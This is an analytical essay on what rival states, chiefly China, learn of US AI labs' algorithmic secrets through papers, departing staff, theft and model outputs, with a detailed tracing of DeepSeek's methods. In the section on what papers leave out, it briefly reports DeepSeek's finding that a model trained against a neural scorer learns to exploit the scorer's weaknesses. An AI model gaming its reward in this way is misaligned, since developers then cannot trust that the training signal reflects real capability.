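# What Rival States Know About AI Labs' Algorithms, and Whether It Weakens the Case for Withholding Future Research

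## What AI laboratories keep secret and why rivals want it

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems better or cheaper to build or run. The companies that build the most capable systems, called laboratories, publish some of their insights and keep the rest as "algorithmic secrets". Rival states and their companies still learn some of these secrets by reading papers, hiring former laboratory employees, stealing documents, and querying the finished models in bulk to learn from the answers. Nearly all the public evidence concerns the United States and China, so conclusions drawn from it may not hold for other rivals.

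If a rival already knows much of what the laboratories know, the case for withholding the next result depends a good deal on what kind of secret it is. Withholding here means any decision not to publish in full, from a few months' delay to formal classification. Some people in the industry think the rival's knowledge leaves no reason to withhold anything further. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz's firm says on its page for the podcast *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026) that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion".

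### What counts as an algorithmic insight

The fullest public account of what laboratories have to protect comes from the American research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 20 specialists in AI and security, defines algorithmic insights as any know-how that could meaningfully speed up an outsider's progress. The definition excludes model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), raw datasets, computing hardware, and knowledge the whole field already has, such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's numbers during training.

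Helen Toner, who leads a security and technology centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, made nearly the same division in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She said the assets differ enormously in size and use. The weight file of a leading model probably runs to several terabytes. Chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories, most of which are run by one Taiwanese company. An algorithmic secret may be a single sentence in an internal message.

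The line between insights and data is less clear. Under RAND's definition, a new way of cleaning web text at scale is an insight, but the cleaned text is not. Insights aren't completely separate from weights either, because anyone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which a developer applies them:

- Training insights change what a developer trains, or how. The "Chinchilla" result is an example: it showed that many developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used, and that the same training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) went further with a smaller model and more text.
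- Post-training insights improve a model after the main training run, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.
- Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next words and a large model checks them, which shortens the wait.

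The sorting is loose. RAND lists chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, under both post-training and inference.

How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many people have access to it, the forms it exists in, and its observability, meaning how much outsiders can infer from the product itself. Its category matters little. One person can memorize a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. Every engineer who needs the insight for their job might talk about it or take it to another employer. An insight can exist in code, in a slide deck, in a chat channel, or only as tacit knowledge, the practical skill that documents do not fully record. A single training recipe can exist in all of these forms at once, so a rival might obtain it by hacking the lab's systems or through a friendly conversation with an employee.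 A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the product, whereas the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was obvious to competitors once such a model was on sale.

RAND adds two properties that affect an insight's value to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or others discover it independently, which can take weeks or years.

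Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey, so the most valuable insights don't necessarily have the bulk that would make them easier to guard. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. This is the judgement of workshop participants and not a measurement, but the example is hard to dispute.

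### One stolen model, or a better way to build many

A rival that copies a model's weights immediately has a working model, which it can run, adapt and sell access to without doing any research. But it has only that one model, which becomes outdated as its developer moves on to the next. A rival that steals an algorithmic insight can apply it to every model it builds afterwards, although the insight doesn't provide a working model by itself. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that had learned the core technique before its inventors described it publicly could have made each of its later models far more usable.

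That benefit depends on what the recipient already has. A training recipe is of little use without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though a recipient without them might sell it to someone better equipped or use it to close a particular gap.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the benefit of better algorithms depends on compute. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, and compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally accurately. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Most of the other improvements they tested helped by less than a factor of two each, at any size. When they projected their results to the scale of 2023 models, the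 move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction accounted for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (counted in logarithms). This is a long projection from a largest model of about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. If it holds, a state with large computing clusters gains much more from the same stolen research than a state without them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available compute.

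China has many people who can use a good idea. Toner told the senators that its AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that a policy that assumes they only steal would be a mistake. RAND points to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the compute and budget. The real saving was probably smaller than DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million suggests, because that figure covers only the final training run and not the research before it. Analysts have put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. Still, good methods clearly made up for some of the missing hardware, so a rival under chip export controls has good reason to want more of them, whether it invents them or steals them.

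### How fast the methods improve

The usual yardstick is algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers multiply the two to get effective compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from more than 200 evaluations of language models dating from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, which most people round to threefold. On this estimate, a rival whose methods stood still for two years would need eight times the compute of an up-to-date competitor to reach the same result. Training compute for the largest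 models has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, has grown about fifteenfold a year.

Later estimates mostly run higher, and they are very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint paper from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then modelled a model's capability *C* as

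*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To separate the two influences they estimated *k* within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained to one recipe in several sizes. They used the average, 0.168, to work out how fast *b* was rising among the leading models. It rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) gives a reduction in required compute of about sixfold a year. The trouble is *k*. One Llama family implies a fourfold yearly gain and another twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

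Estimates from other methods vary even more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each capability level and estimates 60-fold progress a year, or about 16-fold when it takes the median across levels. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. The two estimates partly measure different things. MIRI's is closest to a follower's costs, because it measures how quickly a capability level becomes cheaper to reach after someone has reached it. Gundlach's leaves out gains from better data. Anson Ho, lead author of both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that most measured progress may come from data rather than algorithms.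 His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

Threefold a year is therefore a cautious estimate, but it isn't settled. RAND supports it partly with *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured a different quantity, the falling price of running models. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, that paper also found a rate of about threefold a year. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the price estimate rests on two benchmarks and a small group of open models.

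These figures measure the whole field's progress, not the value of any one laboratory's secrets. Much of that progress came from published work, including the transformer and the Chinchilla result. Ho concedes that his 2024 model implicitly assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given moment, so it cannot measure differences in what laboratories know.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separates the effect of training compute on a broad knowledge test from the effects of release date and developer. Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Among smaller models the developer mattered a great deal, and some companies got up to 61 times as much out of the same compute as others. The developer effect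 includes datasets, engineering skill and the use of larger models as teachers as well as methods, so not all of it is secret technique. Microsoft scores about 60 on this measure and DeepSeek 2.3, probably because Microsoft relies heavily on synthetic text to train its small models. The data also end before most of today's reasoning models appeared.

This result and the Gundlach experiments seem to differ on how much secrets would help a rival short of chips. Better architecture helps most in very large training runs, but company know-how makes the most difference in small models. Both can be true if the know-how in small models is mainly about data and teaching, although neither paper tests that. Either way, secrets seem to supplement compute, and to help more below the frontier than at it.

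### Three things "the rival already knows" can mean

People who say China already knows what American laboratories know may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

A lab's secrets may mean the stock of insights it has built up so far. Toner cites the case of an intruder who entered OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology. Those details could have added to someone else's stock, but we can't infer from the theft whether anyone outside OpenAI knows the methods it devised in 2025.

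They may mean absorptive capacity, a rival's ability to understand a new result and use it. Toner's remark about innovative scientists concerns this capacity, as does DeepSeek's record. A country can have a lot of it without having stolen anything, and the more it has, the more it can do with the next insight it gets.

Or they may mean standing access, such as a recruited employee or an undetected intrusion, that will give a rival a laboratory's future results as well as its past ones. The investor Marc Andreessen was talking about something like this when he called security at American AI laboratories porous and recalled the Soviet spies at Los Alamos (Fortune, 2024). If a rival has such access, a laboratory that holds back a paper may be keeping it from everyone except that rival. Horowitz's podcast page also implies standing access, but its only evidence is the nationality of the staff,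 which does not show that any of them is passing on results.

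## Estimating what rivals learned from published research

A rival needs neither a spy nor a recruit to learn what a laboratory has published, and published research leaves a clearer trail than any other channel. The tempting way to estimate what a rival has learned from it is to count the papers American laboratories have put out and assume that Chinese engineers have absorbed them all. But that only measures what was available to read. A better procedure works backwards from a model the rival has actually built:

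1. List the methods the model uses, from its technical report and any released code.
2. Trace each method to its first publication.
3. Record the time between that publication and the rival's use of the method.
4. Mark every method with no earlier public origin.

The result is a minimum estimate of what the rival knows. The rival either invented the methods marked in step 4 or got them through a channel that leaves no public record, and the procedure alone can't show which. The procedure also works only where developers describe their models. Many Chinese companies do so in detail, but a military programme would publish no such reports, so the estimate covers companies and not the state.

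### DeepSeek-V3 and R1, method by method

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The gaps below are the number of months between a method's first publication and the release of the model that draws on it.

| Method | First published by | Date | Model | Gap |
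|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (only a few of many sub-networks run for each piece of text) | Google | January 2017 | V3 | 95 |
| Transformer | Google | June 2017 | V3 | 90 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind | June 2017 | R1 | 91 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Google | January 2022 | R1 | 36 |
| Multi-token prediction (the model learns to predict several tokens ahead) | Meta | April 2024 | V3 | 8 |
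| Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) | DeepSeek | February 2024 | R1 | 11 |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek | May 2024 | V3 | 7 |
| Load balancing without an extra penalty term | DeepSeek | August 2024 | V3 | 4 |

The longest gaps mean little because DeepSeek was founded only in 2023 and could not have used the transformer much sooner than it did. Multi-token prediction is the informative case among the Western methods. Eight months after Meta's paper, DeepSeek had the idea working in V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its engineers had also changed the method. Meta's version predicts the extra tokens (word fragments) in parallel, while V3 predicts them one after another, so each prediction can draw on the one before.

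Even this gap depends on which earlier paper counts as the source. DeepSeek's report on its 2026 model also credits a 2020 paper for the same idea, which would lengthen the gap from eight months to more than four years. A reference list shows which earlier work researchers acknowledge, but it doesn't prove where they first encountered an idea.

The techniques in the last three rows are DeepSeek's own work, as far as the public record shows. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a transformer uses when generating text. The transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, which becomes very large in a long text. DeepSeek's method compresses each token's record into a much smaller vector and reconstructs what is needed from it.

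GRPO is a way of training a model by trial and error. The usual algorithm, OpenAI's proximal policy optimization (2017), needs a second model to estimate how good an answer is likely to be, and that second model is often about as large as the one in training. GRPO does without it. The developer has the model answer the same question several times, scores each answer, and compares each score with the group's:

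*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ determines how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it. For R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. If four are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, *A*ᵢ is about +1.73 for each right answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

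*DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and two colleagues with refining it. This is evidence that DeepSeek developed the method itself, as is GRPO's open derivation from OpenAI's algorithm, though neither rules out a hint from elsewhere.

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army research scientist, says in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that a Chinese laboratory made R1 by recombining Western techniques under severe limits on compute. He is right that R1 builds on Western techniques, but GRPO and latent attention do more than recombine them. A rival that can produce such methods would make progress even if American laboratories stopped publishing.

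### The four months between o1-preview and R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. The true gap was shorter, because DeepSeek had put a preview called R1-Lite online on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also describes how DeepSeek's engineers used an R1-series model to teach V3 to reason.

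The gap also does not show how long DeepSeek needed to copy OpenAI's method, because DeepSeek was already working in the same direction. Its researchers had published GRPO seven months before o1-preview, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they used it to raise a small model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

OpenAI published no recipe for o1-preview, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. But it disclosed in its announcement that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. This was a strong hint about where to use compute for a team that already had a reinforcement learning algorithm for mathematics. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, by rewarding only correct final answers and a fixed format. The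 model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

A count of papers can understate a rival's knowledge as well as overstate it. Anyone who had counted OpenAI's papers in the autumn of 2024 would have found no description of the technique and might have concluded that rivals lacked it. It is unclear how much o1-preview helped DeepSeek, which might have developed the technique without it, and OpenAI has alleged that distillation from its own models played a part. Rivals can also learn from what researchers say. Besides private conversations, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count conference presentations among the major risks, and neither necessarily leaves a paper to trace.

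### A Chinese technical report from 2026

The same exercise on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, turns up newer borrowings:

- Muon is an optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's numbers at each training step. Keller Jordan and colleagues described it on a personal website in 2024. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI adapted it to large language models in early 2025, and DeepSeek credits both.
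- An "attention sink" lets part of the model pay almost no attention to earlier text when nothing there is relevant. "Clamping" caps extreme values that destabilize training. For both, DeepSeek cites a 2025 publication by OpenAI, almost certainly the one that accompanied gpt-oss, the models whose weights OpenAI released that August.
- On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own attempts, with teacher models as the guide. DeepSeek used it to merge its own specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields into one. It cites a 2024 paper and a 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up.

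DeepSeek's own contributions include two forms of compressed attention. When processing a million tokens of text, V4 needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model needed, and 10 per cent of the memory for earlier text. V4 again uses GRPO.

V4 appeared within ten months of gpt-oss, so these borrowings were quick. They came from a personal website, a company's blog and an open model release, all of which a count of journal and conference papers would miss. OpenAI publishes little about how it trains its leading models, but it gave its rivals at least one stabilizing trick by releasing a smaller model. DeepSeek's engineers found that clamping removed the extreme values without hurting performance.

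V4 uses up-to-date methods, but DeepSeek itself estimates that the model's reasoning is three to six months behind the leading models. Compute probably explains some of that gap, and unpublished research may explain some of it too.

### What papers leave out

Laboratories do not publish most of their failed experiments, and the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 excludes what those experiments cost. A reader learns which design worked but little about the ones that failed, and may have to spend money testing them again. Some papers do describe what to avoid. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the engineers avoided using a neural network to score reasoning because, over a long training run, the model learns to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. That warning could save another laboratory a good deal of compute.

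Published data recipes are even scarcer. *DeepSeek-V4* reports more than 32 trillion tokens of training text and names the categories (mathematics, code, web pages, long documents), but not their proportions. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected for V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on knowledge indirectly, but says it did not seek this material out. If the material helped, part of R1's ability came from training data that no list of methods would include.

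Data may now matter more than the published outline of a training recipe. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports on leading image-generation systems from April 2025 to April 2026. All ten teams followed the same four training stages but differed in caption quality, data filtering, the variant of reinforcement learning and how they merged specialist models. Language models may not follow the same pattern, but the comparison fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that some developers get far more out of the same compute than others. It also suggests that a rival can have a seemingly complete list of methods and still lack much of what makes them work.

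A published formula usually contains settings, which are numbers that someone has to choose. In GRPO, one of these, the clip ratio, limits how much a single update can change the model. The January 2025 version of the R1 paper gave the formula without this value. A longer revision gives it as 10 and calls it crucial, because the model stops learning from many tokens if the value is too low, and training can become unstable if it is too high.

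In the meantime, other teams had to work out their own solutions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), of the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, report in *DAPO* that a plain version of GRPO scored 30 on a mathematics competition where DeepSeek had scored 47 from the same starting model. After several changes, they reached 50. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopts their variant, citing its better stability and performance. So a capable team needed some ingenuity and a short delay, about two months, to get the published method working as well as DeepSeek's.

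DeepSeek faced the same problem when it used a method from published research. V4 includes a modified form of "hyper-connections", which widen the channels that carry information between a model's layers. When DeepSeek's engineers stacked many layers, training often became unstable, so they added a mathematical constraint to keep the signals from growing.

A count of published papers overstates what a rival has learned from them. The rival's engineers may never have read a given paper, or may have failed to make its method work in a large model. The only evidence that they succeeded is a finished model that uses the method.

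### How leading laboratories stopped publishing

The early disputes were about releasing models, not about describing methods. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper on the model but held back the full version, citing the risk of mass-produced spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages. In August, two researchers from Brown University released a replica of the full model, with the same 1.5 billion parameters, built largely from the published description. OpenAI released its own full version that November. Withholding the weights while publishing the method had delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months.

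OpenAI published the size and architecture of GPT-3 in 2020, though it sold access to the model and kept the weights private. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method from the technical report, citing both competition and safety.

Google, which had published the transformer and much else in the table above, kept publishing openly for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. These accounts come from insiders, not a published policy, so it is hard to know how many papers the review has stopped.

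By 2026 the main public document on a leading American model was usually a system card or model card, which covers test results, risks and safeguards but includes little about how the developer built the model. *GLM-5* (2026), a Chinese laboratory's February report on its own model, cites a system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Rivals can still learn from some releases, such as gpt-oss and the papers that companies judge harmless.

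Leading Chinese laboratories kept publishing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) records that DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows free reproduction and broad reuse. DeepSeek also published V4's layer count, learning rates and batch sizes, along with two improvised fixes for unstable training that its engineers admit they do not fully understand. The GPT-4 report contains no comparable detail.

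All this weakens a common argument, made by Dotterrer at the Modern War Institute, that ideas in AI cannot be hoarded because leading laboratories release "detailed technical reports and training methodologies". His examples are the transformer, chain-of-thought reasoning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, all of which American laboratories published between 2017 and 2022, before the GPT-4 report. These examples show that published ideas spread, but not how quickly an idea spreads when its discoverers withhold it. On that question o1-preview is better evidence, though it is a single case and OpenAI advertised the central idea.

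The change also makes the tracing procedure less useful. If an American laboratory discovers a method in 2026 and doesn't publish it, and a Chinese laboratory describes the same method a year later, an outside analyst will credit the Chinese laboratory with inventing it, even though it may have stolen it. Such cases will become more common as American laboratories publish less.

### What American laboratories learn from Chinese papers

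GRPO is the clearest example of knowledge moving the other way. DeepSeek published it in February 2024, but *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes its popularity to its efficiency and the success of R1. Researchers at Meta used it in February 2025, about five weeks after R1 came out, in SWE-RL, a project that trained a model to repair software. American engineers could have read about GRPO from the start, but many seem to have adopted it only after they saw a strong model that relied on it.

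American developers also follow Chinese work on the design of whole models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from an American start-up, cites two of Moonshot's papers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from the chip maker AMD, cites DeepSeek's reports on V2, V3 and V4. A report may cite a paper because it borrows the design or only because it mentions the model in a comparison, so these citations are weaker evidence than Meta's use of GRPO.

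It is harder to see what the leading closed laboratories have learned from others' research, since they don't publish lists of the methods they use. The best available account is anecdotal. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece by two Stanford students in The Stanford Review, quotes an unnamed researcher at a leading laboratory as saying that many of the most exciting papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback now come from China. It also reports that American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one at ICLR, a leading conference, in 2021, and that the numbers were almost equal by 2025. The piece relies on anonymous sources, and its conference figures have the same faults as any other count of papers. Still, researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic are unlikely to ignore half of their field's literature.

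Researchers also routinely use Chinese models. In one Stanford course the students describe, they could use only Alibaba's Qwen models for their final projects. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among research papers relying on a single family of models, Chinese families made up 60.5 per cent of the open-weight use, and Qwen alone made up nearly half. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in 0.7 per cent of the papers.

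Developers can use a model without knowing how to make one. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of Thomson, a family of models for professional work whose developers started from Qwen's weights and trained them further. The developers reached a high level without training a model from scratch, but they still lack access to the details of how Alibaba made Qwen.

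## Estimating what moved with people

Technical reports leave out most failed experiments and the reasons behind many settings, but the people who did the work remember them. When they change employers, they take that knowledge with them, and no reference list records the transfer. An analyst has to infer it from who moved, when, and what they had worked on.

### Tacit knowledge in weapons and in software

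The classic argument that documents are not enough is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that building a bomb takes skill that equations and diagrams do not capture. They concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them.

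In an article for The Independent, the two sociologists recall that Eugene Wigner advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

The argument applies only partly to AI. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists' definition of explicit knowledge, which covers whatever people can write down and copy by impersonal means, including computer files. A training pipeline consists largely of such files. A state with drawings of a bomb still needs machinists and a factory to build it, whereas a copied training script will run on suitable hardware much as it did in the original laboratory. A rival that has a lab's code but not its people is therefore better off than a state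 that has only drawings of a bomb.

Still, code records the final choice but rarely the reason for it. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team that struggled with DeepSeek's published training formula needed about two months to match DeepSeek's result. A former DeepSeek engineer could probably have told them about the missing setting in one conversation.

The tacit share of know-how may also be shrinking. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, pointed out in testimony to a US congressional commission that companies are now writing down their working knowledge so that AI agents can use it (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). He expects this to increase the fraction of a company's know-how that an intruder can copy. If he is right, rivals will have less need to hire people and more to gain from hacking.

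### Following individual researchers

An estimate of what moved with one person takes five steps:

1. Identify who moved, and confirm it with the researcher or the new employer.
2. Work out which projects the person had access to.
3. Find the date they left, which may be months before they started the new job.
4. Estimate how fast that knowledge ages.
5. Check whether the new employer had the compute and staff to use it.

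Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to the Chinese internet company Tencent is the best documented. VietTimes' *Rời OpenAI về Trung Quốc ở tuổi 27* reports that he joined OpenAI in August 2024 and led work on its first agent that could operate a computer. The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team* reports that he left in September 2025. He joined Tencent that December and is now its chief AI scientist, in charge of developing its Hunyuan models.

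The public record shows which projects he worked on at OpenAI, but not how much access he had to other teams' work. He also had expertise that never belonged to OpenAI. As a doctoral student at Princeton, he helped develop and publish two well-known methods for getting language models to reason and act.

Tencent released its first model under Yao, a preview of Hy3, in April 2026, seven months after he left OpenAI. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, then by April methods unchanged since September 2025 would have needed about 1.8 times as much compute as current ones (2^(7/8)). If the compute needed instead falls tenfold a year, which Ho now thinks most likely, the figure is about 3.8. Both calculations assume that everything Yao knew aged at the field's average rate, but a particular trick may be obsolete within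 weeks, and a sense of which experiments are worth running can last for years.

Compute is harder to check from outside. Hy3 has 295 billion parameters, so Tencent can evidently train a fairly large model, but DeepSeek's V4 has more than five times as many, and Hy3's size does not show how much more Tencent could do. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push* reports that Yao has suggested China's advantage may lie in smaller, more efficient models. Most Chinese companies could do far less with such a hire. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) thinks only about a dozen companies can sustain heavy spending on training models from scratch.

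Yao's changes at Tencent are a better guide to what he brought. In *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, 郑 (2026) reports that Yao discarded a large amount of unhelpful training data before the launch of Hy3. He also shifted the team's goal from leaderboard rankings to users' experience, and had engineers develop the model together with Tencent's consumer app. These changes look more like a senior researcher's judgement about what matters than OpenAI secrets, although outsiders would be unlikely to hear of a secret if he had used one.

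His own account also suggests this. In Sinica's machine-translated conversation *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey*, he said that AI methods had matured and that choosing good problems was now harder. But he was speaking at a Tencent event, where he was unlikely to credit his former employer's unpublished methods.

An outsider also can't tell how much of Hy3's improvement was due to him. Tencent attributes the gains over the preview partly to more computing power in post-training, and it had also been hiring from its Chinese competitors. ChinaTechNews reports that over about a year, nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the ByteDance unit that builds its foundation models, and that roughly 30 of them went to Tencent.

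Those departures also affect the estimate for Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. Wu joined Google in 2008, became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and worked on its Gemini models. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reports that he moved to ByteDance in February 2025. He was senior enough at Google that he probably had broader access than Yao had at OpenAI, though his knowledge of Google's methods is older than Yao's knowledge of OpenAI's. Anything he taught his colleagues at Seed may since have reached Tencent with the people who left, so an estimate that covers only ByteDance could miss it.

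Two other moves are harder to assess. The Business Times' *归国者* reports that Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026. His former job suggests he had access to valuable post-training methods, but there is little public information about what he has done with them since.

Tencent confirmed in July 2026 that it had hired Tian Yonglong, a computer vision specialist who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Job titles in the press are a poor basis for estimating what someone has passed on, and reports disagree about Tian's. TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) put him in charge of Hunyuan's multimodal models in September, while ChinaTechNews later described a recruit from ByteDance as head of Tencent's multimodal team.

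None of these reports accuses any of the four people of taking confidential material. Employees who move can generally use their skill and experience in the new job. The US case against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, by contrast, was based on copying files.

### Counting researchers

Individual cases cannot show how common such moves are. The most direct count comes from three headhunters who spoke to the Financial Times in April 2026. They had helped about 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the previous twelve months, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to a South Korean newspaper article (이, *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 '귀환 가속'*). Thirty is a minimum, because other researchers moved without these recruiters. The increase may partly reflect growth in the recruiters' business.

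Surveys of conference authors cover far more people but are less direct. The most often quoted figure, that 38 per cent of top AI researchers in the United States are Chinese, comes from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, took a random sample of 186 papers from the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and looked up the careers of their 867 authors. It counted researchers as Chinese if they had taken their first degree in China.

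Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* reports that 38 per cent of the authors working in the United States had taken that degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States, up from 27 and 31 per cent in 2019. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the whole sample and a wider one for subgroups. The one-point difference is therefore meaningless, and the 11-point rise in the share with Chinese degrees is about as large as the combined error of the two surveys.

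MacroPolo counted conference authors, including university professors and students, not company staff, but journalists sometimes report its figure as a claim about companies. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, for example, wrote that almost 40 per cent of employees in American AI laboratories are Chinese. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the people credited with GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The same article mentions a leaked list on which half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. A single national percentage is therefore not a reliable estimate for any particular laboratory.

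The newest survey is much larger. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) covers 10,280 researchers, about 40 per cent of NeurIPS 2025 authors. Of these, 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27 and 46 per cent, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Of those with a first degree from China, 69 per cent worked there, up from 57 per cent. Researchers educated in China still increased their share of the American workforce by four percentage points, because China was producing many more of them.

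The share of researchers working in China can rise without people leaving American jobs. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked the 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three worked elsewhere. Because the group is small, the true rate of return to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 17 per cent. Even if few people leave, their departures can be important. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI. DeepSeek later used Moonshot's work on the Muon optimizer.

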